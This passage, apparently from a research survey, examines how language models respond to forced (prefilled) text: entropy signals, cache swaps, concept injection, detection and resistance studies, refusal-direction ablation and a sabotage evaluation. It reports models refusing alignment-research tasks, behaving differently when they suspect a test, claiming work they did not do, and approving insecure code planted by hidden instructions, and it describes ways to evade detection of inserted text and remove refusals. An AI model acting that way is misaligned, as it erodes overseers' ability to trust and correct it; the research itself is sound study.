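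Two networks may play the same criminal differently. A tester can force the same opening on both and compare how they continue. If one supplies dangerous details and the other keeps the criminal's voice but leaves them out, the difference comes from the networks, even if the Assistant is not speaking in either reply.

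## Whether the model's internal states mark forced text as foreign

A standard model keeps no record of which words in its turn it sampled and which someone forced, whichever character is speaking. This supports the view that every continuation is the model's own behavior. The rival view is that forced text takes the model outside its normal behavior. That view would be much stronger if there were evidence that the model's internal states differ when its turn contains words it would not have written.

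However, a model predicts how likely each word is before that word appears, and it can use these predictions later. Two sets of experiments look for signs that models compare the words in their turn with what they predicted.

### More certainty on its own text

G. and Lindsey tested whether a model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token, marks text as foreign. They collected answers to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other post-trained models. Llama had lower entropy when processing its own answers than when processing any other model's. The gap was largest when the answers were in the assistant's turn, but it remained when they were in the user's turn or had no chat markers. Because Llama's answers might have been easier to predict, the researchers then had each model process all five sets of answers. Each model's entropy was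 lowest on its own text.

They summarize the difference as entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text, but its size depends on what that text is compared with. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages, which differ from chat replies in much more than authorship. When the comparison was with other models' answers to the same questions, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters.

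The effect was absent in base models and essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters, and it grew with model size. The developers of OLMo 3 32B released versions from several stages of its training, which show when the effect appeared. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example replies, it was more certain on its own text only in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere it was less certain on its own text than on other models'. A second stage, which trains on preferences between replies, extended the effect to the user's turn and to plain text, and reinforcement learning then widened it. The first two stages don't require the model to train on its own output, so a model can apparently acquire the effect without doing so.

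Part of the explanation is surprise. G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying probability to a fixed context and found that the change in entropy roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Here H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it and S the token's surprise. The sensitivity a was similar in base and post-trained models. The constant β, which is the change in entropy after a token as surprising as expected, was near zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply. For example, with invented values of a = 0.2, β = −0.4 and H = 0.5 nats, a token with a surprise of 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.3, while one with a surprise of 2.5 raises it to 0.7. The model therefore becomes steadily more certain over a series of expected words, but a series of unexpected ones can keep it uncertain.

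The model also uses an internal signal of surprise. When the researchers pushed its activity toward the pattern for high surprise, output entropy rose, and when they pushed it toward low surprise, entropy fell. Another pattern tracks entropy, but pushing the model's activity along it hardly changed the output, so the model doesn't always rely on the patterns researchers can read.

Another test replaced the assistant's turns with text from Qwen-2.5-3B, a much smaller model. Llama's internal patterns for surprise and entropy then lay in directions nearly unrelated to those on its own text, even though the chat format was the same. Someone with access to the model's activity could probably use this difference to tell the two kinds of text apart. The difference might reflect the smaller model's style or quality as much as the change of author.

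All of this could happen without the model representing that it wrote something, because familiar wording would be enough. G. and Lindsey leave open whether the model relies on style, on the character it usually writes, on a comparison with its plans, or on some mixture of these.

### Topics settled in advance

A model may also expect its whole reply to be about a particular subject. The haggis example comes from a set of eight pairs of requests. One request in each pair leaves the subject open, asking for any food, sport or philosopher, and the other names a specific one. G. and Lindsey collected 50 replies to each open request. On all eight, the post-trained model chose fewer different subjects than its base model, and chose its most common subject more often.

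They then forced an opening that named a subject, such as "Haggis is", after each request in the pair. In the post-trained model, the rest of the reply had higher entropy after the open request in every area. The forced words were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how well they fitted the request. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a subject narrows an otherwise unconstrained reply.

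G. and Lindsey conclude that post-trained models choose a subject before writing the first word, and that a forced opening on another subject conflicts with this plan. The 50 replies alone don't establish the timing, because a model that chose its subject only when it reached the noun, but nearly always chose the same one, would produce the same replies. The entropy results fit a plan, but they could also arise just because the opening is unusual after that request. To look for the plan itself, the researchers intervened in the model's stored calculations.

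### Swapping the stored request

As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, and later steps use them through attention. The two requests in each pair have the same number of tokens, so the researchers could replace the stored results for one with those for the other without changing any visible text.

Researchers told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its reply. They asked it to answer a question, look for signs of this and end with a verdict. When it freely answered an open request about food, it correctly reported that nobody had forced the opening. The researchers then swapped in the stored results for a request to describe haggis. The model's own choice of food no longer matched the cache, and it wrongly reported a forced opening. They could produce this false alarm in all eight areas, though in some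 only by choosing the right moment for the swap.

The swap also worked in reverse. The model correctly identified a forced opening about haggis as prefilled. When the researchers swapped in the results for the haggis request, the opening matched the cache and the model no longer detected it. They tested this swap in the five areas where a short forced opening reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward, it was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

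The swap changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete. A swap that late should have made no difference if the model had marked the opening as foreign while writing and only retrieved that mark later. The model apparently makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict.

This suggested that the verdict and the entropy effect have different causes, and G. and Lindsey tested that idea. They calculated how the swap changed the information that attention carried forward, then separated the part of that change along the directions that encode surprise and entropy from the rest. Adding only the surprise and entropy part didn't change the verdict, while adding only the rest reproduced the whole effect of the swap. A forced opening can therefore make a model less certain without making it report anything unusual, and a report of forced text doesn't have to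 come from the surprise signal.

The reasons a model gives for its verdict may also be unreliable. In one sample reply about a color, Llama, which had been instructed to look for changes of style, correctly detected a forced opening and explained that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. Yet in the swap experiments the researchers reversed verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so those verdicts depended on something other than style.

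### A thought planted before the word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested Claude models with a single forced word. Claude read a sentence, for example about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude typically called it an accident.

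Lindsey then used a technique called concept injection to try to make Claude accept the word. To get a pattern specific to bread, Lindsey took the model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activity for 100 other words. Lindsey added this pattern to Claude's activity while it processed the sentence about the painting, without changing the visible conversation.

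With the idea in place, Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to disown the word. It sometimes said it had meant "bread" and invented a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. Once, it began such an explanation but backed away from it as too far-fetched.

Lindsey ran 50 random pairings of sentence and word, and measured the apology rate, the share of trials in which Claude said the word was unintended:

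| Planted idea | Where Lindsey planted it | Apology rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | High |
| The forced word | On the sentence, before the forced word | Lower |
| A random other word | On the sentence, before the forced word | No comparable drop |
| The forced word | On the question, after the forced word | No comparable drop |

The third condition shows that disturbing the model's activity is not enough, because the planted idea has to match the word. The fourth shows that an active idea of bread when the question arrives is not enough either. Lindsey also tested whether Claude could still copy out the sentence, to check that the planted idea had not overwritten the text.

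The drop was largest when Lindsey planted the idea slightly more than halfway through the network's layers. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. The smaller drops are less certain because Lindsey reported each model's largest drop across many layers and strengths. If a model's true apology rate is 80%, the standard error over 50 trials is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or nearly 6 percentage points. The lowest of 30 independent results would then fall about 12 points below 80% by chance. The scoring also favored larger drops, because it did not count a reply as an apology if Claude accepted the word and then backtracked.

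Lindsey concludes that some models check their earlier "intentions" when they judge whether they meant a word. In this account an intention is the model's earlier prediction of the next word, which for the Assistant is also what the software samples from. Lindsey calls a self-report introspective if it meets four conditions:

- it is accurate;
- it depends on the state it describes;
- that dependence runs through the model's internal processing and not through its written output;
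- the model represents the state as a state of its own before it describes it.

Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated the fourth condition directly, and most of the dispute is about it.

### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

The main critics studied a different experiment from the same paper, one that involved no forced text. Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might plant a thought in its mind and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted thought in about 20% of trials, and it reported none in 100 trials where nothing was planted.

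Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, the model's report must depend on information that isn't available from the input text alone (privileged access), and the model must represent its own state as such (second-order computation). Their example is a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the model's activity exceeds some threshold, which could be very reliable without the model monitoring anything about itself.

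Singh and colleagues added a condition to the planted-thought test in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not alter its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both detected planted thoughts at rates above chance, also reported a planted thought in many of these new trials. When given a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from manipulated internal activity. The models may have been responding to a general oddity rather than to a change in their internal activity.

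This criticism applies only partly to forced words. Claude's ordinary apologies are not evidence of privileged access, because anyone who read the transcript could guess that "bread" was a strange response to a sentence about a painting. The planted idea is better evidence, because the visible text was the same in every condition and only Claude's internal activity differed. A general sense of oddity also explains those results poorly, since planting any unrelated idea makes the model's state unusual, but only the idea that matched the forced word made Claude more willing to accept that word.

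The second condition is still unmet. A circuit could compare the forced word with earlier activity and make the model more likely to say "I meant to say that" when the two match, without representing either as the model's own thought. Lindsey suggests a similar mechanism, in which attention heads check whether a word matches the model's earlier prediction. Such a check would be useful for ordinary prediction and could help a model notice forced text in a jailbreak. It would be more like the threshold rule than like a person reflecting on what they had meant to say.

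Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models introspect in some sense but argue that the models detect a disturbance without identifying its content. They planted 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of the planted concepts but named only 13.9% correctly. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time. If the model had partial access to the planted concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it.

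Forced words pose a different problem because the model can read the word in the text and doesn't have to guess it. Lindsey's result also depends on content, since planting "bread" helped Claude accept "bread" and planting another word did not. The two findings are compatible if models use one mechanism to notice a disturbance and another to check a word against what came before. Lindsey's results suggest this, because the layer that worked best for planted thoughts, about two thirds of the way through the network, was not effective in the test with forced words.

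In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's acknowledgment "Ok" with a forced concept word, such as "Bread", before asking about planted thoughts. When they planted nothing, neither model ever reported a planted thought, so the forced word alone did not trigger false reports of altered activity. They didn't ask whether the model had meant to say the word, so Lindsey's finding remains untested on these models.

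In another of their controls, planted activity distorted Qwen's answers. At one setting, 29% of the answers included the claim that it felt as though it had hands. A bias toward agreeing could therefore also make a model accept a forced word, but the same bias should have appeared when Lindsey planted a random word.

Results with planted thoughts also vary widely between laboratories. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, whereas the same model detected up to 31.7% of planted thoughts in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments. A model may also register a planted concept internally but deny noticing it. *Latent Introspection* describes a Qwen model that denied that concepts had been planted in its context, even though its internal activity contained clear signs of them. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. When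 the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in AI systems, the Qwen model's sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

### Remembering or recomputing

When someone asks a model whether it meant to say "bread", it could go back to the sentence about the painting, work out what it would have said and compare that with the word in its turn. This explanation is simpler than the idea that the model consults its earlier intentions, because it requires no memory of a plan. Singh and colleagues raise a similar possibility about models that predict their own behavior. Such a model could simulate its response and use the simulation to answer, which would give it privileged access without any second-order computation.

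Lindsey's experiment rules out only the most extreme version of recomputing, in which the model starts again from the raw text. That version predicts no change in the apology rate, because the text was identical in every condition. But a model that looks back at a sentence normally uses the partly processed results stored there, and Lindsey planted the idea of bread in those results. A fresh attempt to find a word would then lean toward "bread". Planting the idea on the later question would leave the sentence's stored results unchanged, so the attempt would produce some other word and the model would apologize. This kind of recomputing predicts every row of the table. Lindsey recognizes that many possibilities lie between the two explanations.

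The cache swap has the same weakness. The stored results that G. and Lindsey replaced contained the request in processed form, along with any plan. After the swap, the cache would contain something like a request to describe haggis, to which "Haggis is" is a natural reply and an answer about pizza is not. The model's judgment of the forced text would therefore change whether it was based on a stored plan or only on the request.

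A researcher might separate the two explanations by planting the idea only at the last position before the reply, where the model makes its prediction, and leaving the stored sentence unchanged. If the model uses its earlier prediction, it should apologize less. If it computes a new answer from the sentence, the planted idea should have little effect.

Whether the model remembers or recomputes that a word was unintended would matter to anyone who claims it "was going to say something else" before a tester forced its words. Remembering requires that the model's activity before the forced word included something that amounted to an expectation of a different word, and that the model later used it. If the model recomputes, the judgment that the word was unintended might not exist until someone asks for it.

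When forced text is harmful, there is a third explanation for why a model might disown it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced harmful openings into the responses of ten open models and then asked them Lindsey's question. They traced much of the models' ability to disown the resulting text to the mechanism behind refusals. A model can disown a dangerous answer because it is the kind it refuses to give, without checking whether it had planned to give it.

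### Unintended words and inserted words

On any of these explanations, the model's response depends on how well the words fit, which is an imperfect guide to who wrote them. Suppose a model would answer "bread" to the sentence about the painting once in 1,000 tries. If it samples that word, its text and stored results are the same as if a researcher had forced it, so it will disown the word just as often. An apology that blamed someone else would then be mistaken, even though the word was unlikely.

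A model can also fail to detect that a word was forced. If a researcher forces the word that the model would most probably have produced, nothing about the word is unusual for the model, and it will usually answer that the word was intended. That answer is accurate about the model's tendencies, even though the model didn't produce the word.

The view that continuations are the model's own is therefore right that nothing inside a standard model separates a typed word from the same word sampled in the same place. But unexpected text can put the model in a measurably different state, whoever wrote it, as the rival view holds. Someone investigating a suspicious transcript can treat the model's denial that it wrote a word as evidence of tampering only to the extent that such unexpected words come from tampering more often than from chance. The software's record of which tokens it sampled would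 show whether the word was typed or sampled, without asking the model.

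## Whether models can report or resist words they did not write

An investigator often has a transcript but no record of which tokens the model sampled. The investigator can ask the model whether it wrote the words, and two studies from June 2026 tested how far to trust the answer. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with harmless preferences, and Nguyen and colleagues with harmful requests.

### Changing course without reporting anything

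A model that backs away from forced harmful text may be refusing the content, whether or not it has noticed that someone inserted the text. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 write thousands of everyday questions with two options, such as tea or coffee, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and used it only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences, and seven other models also had enough to test.

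The researchers then forced text into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn. The text argued either for the model's usual choice or against it. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether all of its earlier text was its own, and allowed only the answers "me" and "not me". To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position differed from the one in the forced text.

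In the earlier example of a model that prefers indie games to blockbusters, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the forced text in all three places. After the forced reasoning, it wrote "Actually though, wait" and chose indie games. After the forced opening, it finished praising blockbusters, then said it would lean toward indie games itself. After the invented earlier reply, it said "Honestly? Indie games." and gave its reasons. Claude did not mention inserted text in any of the three replies. Someone reading the transcripts would probably conclude that it had changed its mind.

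Claude's answers to the question about authorship often disagreed with its behavior. These are its results when the forced text opposed its preference:

| Place of the forced text | Said "not me" | Said "not me" but followed the text | Said "me" but resisted the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude never labeled an unaltered reply "not me". Across all eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

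For these figures, Wang and colleagues had each model, including Claude, write its own forced text in a separate conversation, where it was told to argue for a given option. "Not me" was therefore the right answer about the conversation in which Claude was asked, although the same network had written the words in another. Claude detected text that did not belong in the conversation, which is different from recognizing another author.

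### Style and preference

To find out what detection depends on, the researchers had four other models rephrase the forced text without changing its argument. Rephrasing multiplied the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would say "not me" by 4.7, enough to raise a 20% detection rate to 54%. For two smaller Claude models, the odds rose by factors of 5.7 and 22.7. Whether the text opposed the model's preference mattered much less, changing the odds for Opus 4.5 by a factor of about 1.7.

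Resistance showed the reverse pattern. Opposing Opus 4.5's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, which would raise a 2% rate to 40%, while rephrasing had little effect. Preference strongly affected resistance in all eight models, but style affected detection in fewer. Gemini 3 Flash detected forced text more often when the text opposed its preference but not when the text was rephrased, and four of the models almost never detected forced text.

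Because detection depends on style, a tester can raise or lower it by changing the style of the forced text. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 five of its own natural replies to imitate while it wrote the forced text, detection fell to 6% in the reasoning and to zero in the other two places. Resistance fell by less. In the opposite test, they rewrote the forced text in absurd styles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned nearly everything in pirate dialect, but DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 pirate passages as its own. Gemma 3 27B disowned 1% of passages in shouted capitals and 96% of those in cutesy internet spelling, so a model that seems unable to detect forced text may detect it when the style differs more.

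Strong disapproval did not improve detection either. The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as a wish for more power. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted forced reasoning 87% of the time, up from 49% on the everyday questions, but its detection fell nearly to chance. It tended to treat the forced text as its own mistake. In one case, the forced reply said that it was immoral to wake a niece for school. Claude reversed the answer and described its first response as "overthinking it to an absurd degree", although it had not written that response.

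Claude's explanations for its "not me" verdicts are also doubtful. When the forced text was in the reasoning, Claude cited an odd structure in 97% of its explanations, chiefly a visible tag that opened a block of thinking. But Claude's unaltered replies begin with the same tag in the examples that Wang and colleagues print, and Claude disowned none of its unaltered replies when it had to answer at once. The tag therefore can't fully explain the quick verdicts, even though Claude cited it when it had room to explain.

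### How much the question gives away

The figures of 9% to 35% come from a question that mentioned that text might have been inserted but allowed no reasoning. With the strongest prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the text forced into its reasoning. When asked only whether it had written every word, with no mention of insertion, Claude did worse than with the standard question in every condition.

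Warning Claude in advance raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. It also made Claude more likely to depart from the position in a genuine earlier turn, which happened 12% of the time with the warning and 1% without it.

Models rarely mention tampering unprompted. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in a set of conversations and asked 14 models to continue them. Fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same team, calls models' ability to notice tampering inconsistent and shallow. The 95% figure shows that Claude can find a mismatch when told to look for one, but evaluators should not expect it to mention one in an ordinary conversation.

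### Clues in longer transcripts

In a continuation test, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts, in which another model had written scenes of serious misconduct by an AI agent. This looks like much better detection than on the preference questions. However, the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Claude behaving this way, so they could not measure how often it would disown its own misconduct.

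For ordinary work they could make that comparison. They collected coding sessions, other agent tasks and chats from six models, then asked each model which ones it had written. Their score, balanced accuracy, is

½ × (share of its own transcripts it claims + share of others' transcripts it disowns)

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. With the basic wording, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on coding sessions and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first reduced its coding score to 52%, although it had helped on the preference questions. A general sense of authorship should not vary this much with the type of transcript and the wording of the question.

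Part of the explanation is success bias, a tendency to claim work that went well. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed successful coding sessions more often than failed ones. When shown a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, Gemini answered, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all coding sessions, including most of its own successful ones. If it had been tested only on other models' work, it would have seemed an excellent detector. A more detailed question raised its balanced accuracy from 54% to 86%, so it had some ability to tell the sessions apart despite its blanket denials.

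Another clue was the hidden tags that the testing software added to some messages when it reloaded them. People reading the transcripts in the software's viewer could not see the tags, but Claude Opus 4.5 could, and it sometimes gave them as its reason for saying "not me". Leaving the tags in shifted its attributions by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 9 points in the other direction on coding sessions. An evaluator who had not inspected the raw input could have mistaken the effect of the tags for self-recognition.

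The experiment with replaced turns removed many of these differences by giving every model the same 198 conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. It would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. Three older GPT models did worse than chance. But the original turns came from public datasets, and the models had not written them either. The experiment therefore measured whether models could spot a turn that didn't match the rest of a conversation, which they can do without recognizing their own writing.

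A model may also notice that something is wrong without being able to find it. When the researchers asked which sentences someone had inserted, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though in most cases the whole turn had been inserted. According to *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), Tyen and colleagues showed a similar gap with faulty reasoning, where models can correct an error if they know where it is but have trouble locating the first one.

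Models may be especially likely to miss small edits to their reasoning. In a post, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report that current LLMs seem to rarely detect tampering with their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that altered tokens at the end of a chain of reasoning can lead models to ignore the correct steps before them. A model can thus accept a forced conclusion even when its own earlier text contradicts it.

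### Harmful replies that models claim as their own

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. They forced each model to begin its replies to 1,085 harmful requests by agreeing, then asked, as Lindsey had, whether it had meant the reply or it was an accident. They focused on requests where the forced opening had changed a safety classifier's verdict on the reply. On average, the models described 25.3% of these forced replies as intended, with rates ranging from 5.9% for Qwen3-4B to 77.1% for Gemma-3-4B.

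A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognizes forced text. Qwen3-4B also claimed only 14.2% of the replies it had written without any forcing. The researchers therefore calculated a recognition gap:

gap = share of unforced replies claimed − share of forced replies claimed

Qwen3-14B claimed 86.8% of its own replies and 12.7% of forced ones, the largest gap at 74.1 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B had a negative gap because it claimed forced replies more often than its own.

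Even a large gap might reflect only disapproval of harmful content, because the forced replies were often harmful and the models' unforced replies were mostly safe. The models' stated reasons fit this account. Llama models cited their policies or guidelines in 51% of their disavowals, and Gemma models attributed the reply to a failure of their safety systems in 53%. Qwen models most often said only that they had not intended the reply.

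Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate disapproval from recognition by replacing the harmful opening with harmless text of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as photosynthesis. The gap should have disappeared if it came from disapproval. They also tried to disable refusal inside the models.

### Removing the refusal direction

A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a vector. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in this space separates a model's activity on harmful requests from its activity on harmless ones, and that removing it suppresses refusals. If **r** is a vector of length 1 in that direction, removing it from the activity **h** gives

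**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **r**) **r**

Nguyen and colleagues made the change permanent by editing the weights so that no layer could write along **r**. For comparison, they removed ten random directions, one at a time. The table gives the recognition gap in percentage points across all requests, so the figures in the first column are smaller than those above for the selected requests.

| Model | Harmful opening | Harmless text instead | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed (average) |
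|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 14.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 34.2 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing the refusal direction nearly closed the gap in all five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so by raising the share of forced replies the model claimed from 28.6% to 60.6%, the same share as for unforced replies. The edit barely affected scores on a general knowledge test, so the change was not simply a result of damaging the models.

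The result supports a link between disowning and refusal, but it does not prove that the model uses the refusal direction when it answers the question. The edited models also complied with harmful requests more often, so their unforced replies may have become more like the forced ones. That would shrink the gap even if the models judged replies the same way as before. Edits using random directions narrowed the gap in three models and eliminated it in Qwen3-14B, so some of the effect may come from editing the weights in any direction. These random edits left the gap intact only in Gemma-3-27B.

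The harmless text gives clearer evidence. The Qwen models showed no gap when the forced text was harmless, so their disavowals seem to express disapproval of the content. The Gemma models disowned harmless text even more readily than harmful text, which disapproval can't explain. They may have recognized the text as foreign, or they may have called it an accident only because a paragraph on photosynthesis is an odd answer to a request for something dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B fell in between.

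### An accident or an intruder

The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers instead asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", Qwen3-14B, which had called most of the selected forced replies unintended, denied tampering in 99.9% of forced cases. It gave the same answer about its unforced replies. Instructing the Qwen models to act gullible and insecure made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better, reporting tampering in 17% of forced cases and 2.5% of unforced ones.

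The two answers from Qwen3-14B do not contradict each other, since a person can regret a remark as a slip without believing that someone else made it. But an auditor who asked only about intention might read "I didn't mean that" as a report of inserted text, even though these models did not report any when asked about it directly.

Nguyen and colleagues then used three methods to train nine of the models to claim their unforced replies and disown the forced ones. The gap between how often the models claimed unforced and forced replies widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, mostly because they claimed more of the unforced ones. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering.

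The training also made most of the models more likely to give harmful answers after a forced opening. Gemma-3-27B did so in 39.6% of cases before training and in 66% to 68% afterward, depending on the method. A second safety classifier showed increases in nearly every case. The training rewarded only the later answer about intention, but the same weights produce both that answer and the continuation, so changing one can change the other. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to disown harmful text afterward will also resist continuing it.

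### Judging familiar work more kindly

Researchers can also look for signs of ownership without asking models about it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the quality or risk of actions such as code changes. The models rated the same action more favorably when it appeared in their own turn than in a user's message in a new conversation. In one setting, models had written insecure code after following a malicious instruction hidden in the files, and they were five times as likely to approve it when it appeared in their own turn.

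The bias was greatest for bad work. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it scored a working solution above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in its previous turn and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Claude Sonnet 4, rating the same GPT-5 code, stayed at 99% even when the code appeared in Claude's turn.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, usually moving the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. In the coding tests, the leniency mostly required that the model had actually written the text and that the text appeared where the model's own output normally does. This is better evidence of sensitivity to authorship than anything a model says when asked, because the action was identical in both formats and the model had no reason to guess who wrote it. Familiar wording could still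 explain the effect, and Khullar and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. They also found some leniency toward computer actions that the model had not generated, so placement alone sometimes matters.

### What a disavowal is worth

The likelihood ratio used earlier for stored knowledge also works for a model's verdict on its own text:

LR = P("not me" | someone forced the text) / P("not me" | the model wrote it)

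On the everyday questions, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned about 35% of forced openings and none of its own in the sample. If the sample included one unaltered reply for each of its 652 stable preferences, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 0.5%, which would make Claude at least 70 times as likely to disown a forced opening as one of its own. An investigator who began with odds of 1 to 10 that the text was forced would end with odds of at least 7 to 1 if Claude disowned it. The answer "me" is much weaker evidence, since Claude gave it for 65% of forced openings and all of its own. It would move the same odds only to 0.65 to 10.

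These numbers do not transfer to misconduct. There the numerator was 0.88, but nobody knows the denominator, which is the share of misconduct Claude had really committed that it would disown. If that share were 80%, the ratio would be 1.1 and the verdict nearly worthless. If it were 1%, the ratio would be 88. Success bias and disapproval suggest a high denominator. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found suggests a lower one, because a model that judges its own bad actions mildly has less reason to disown them.

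None of the experiments shows a model recognizing authorship itself. A standard model keeps no record of which words it sampled, so its answer must rest on something else, which is mostly style for Claude on harmless questions and mostly disapproval for the Qwen models on harmful requests. Either cue can help identify forced text when it happens to coincide with authorship, but careful imitation can remove the style cue, as the drop in detection to zero shows.

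An investigator who wants to rely on a model's disavowal should therefore ask the model the same question about text it is known to have written, matched as closely as possible to the disavowed text in style, subject and outcome. For serious misconduct, that means finding real cases in the developer's logs. Such cases are rare in a well-behaved model, and forced transcripts were meant to replace them.

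## What a test with a forced start says about unforced conduct

Testers force the start of serious misconduct because a well-behaved model may not begin any in thousands of ordinary tasks. People use the results to support three different claims:

- the model would start misconduct when nobody had written any of its words;
- the model would carry on with misconduct already under way in its own turns;
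- someone could make the model misbehave.

A continuation test is direct evidence only that a model would continue misbehaving after a forced start. To find out whether the model would start on its own, a tester has to let it write the whole response and count how often it misbehaves. A tester who only wants to show that someone could make the model misbehave may force any text and try as often as an attacker would. One working method is enough to show this, provided that people outside the laboratory can use it.

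A model that rarely fails on a single attempt can fail much more often when an attacker keeps trying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test of malicious instructions hidden in what the model sees while operating a computer, with none of its output forced. Only 2 of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded (0.07%), but they fell in 2 of the 14 scenarios (about 14%). The rate per attack is the better guide to the risk from a single attempt, and the rate per scenario is the better guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

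### Leaving the start to the model

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would start sabotaging their work on their own. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 were each given the role of research assistant at a leading AI company. The assistant had to help change or monitor the behavior of an AI system, sometimes itself, for example by writing training data that would make the system less inclined to protect itself. An assistant that disliked the aim could quietly do the work badly.

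Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and invented the results of the assistant's commands. It could also rewind the conversation and try again if the assistant refused or mentioned being tested, so one trial might contain several versions of the same conversation. The researchers kept separate figures for misconduct in the last version, in at least one version, and on average across all versions. Misconduct in at least one version is closer to evidence of what someone could get the model to do, while the average is a better guide to what the model tends to do in that setting.

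A grading model flagged a few conversations as sabotage. People read a sample of these, and every one was a false alarm, usually because the assistant had a reasonable justification for doing less than its best work. This is expected when real sabotage is rare. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 contains sabotage, about 99% of the flags will be wrong.

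The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. How much this rules out depends on the number of trials. If a model sabotages none of n independent tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With no sabotage in 1,000 tasks, the rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 300 cases a day in a system that handles 100,000 tasks a day.

The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. The high stakes of the sabotage scenarios were a bigger clue than the simulated software. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through the software, the best model could tell the results from real sessions only 62% of the time.

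Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also refused many of the tasks, sometimes on the grounds that models should be able to report wrongdoing. An open refusal is not sabotage, but it gives the tester no evidence of how the model would have done the task.

### Carrying on after a forced start

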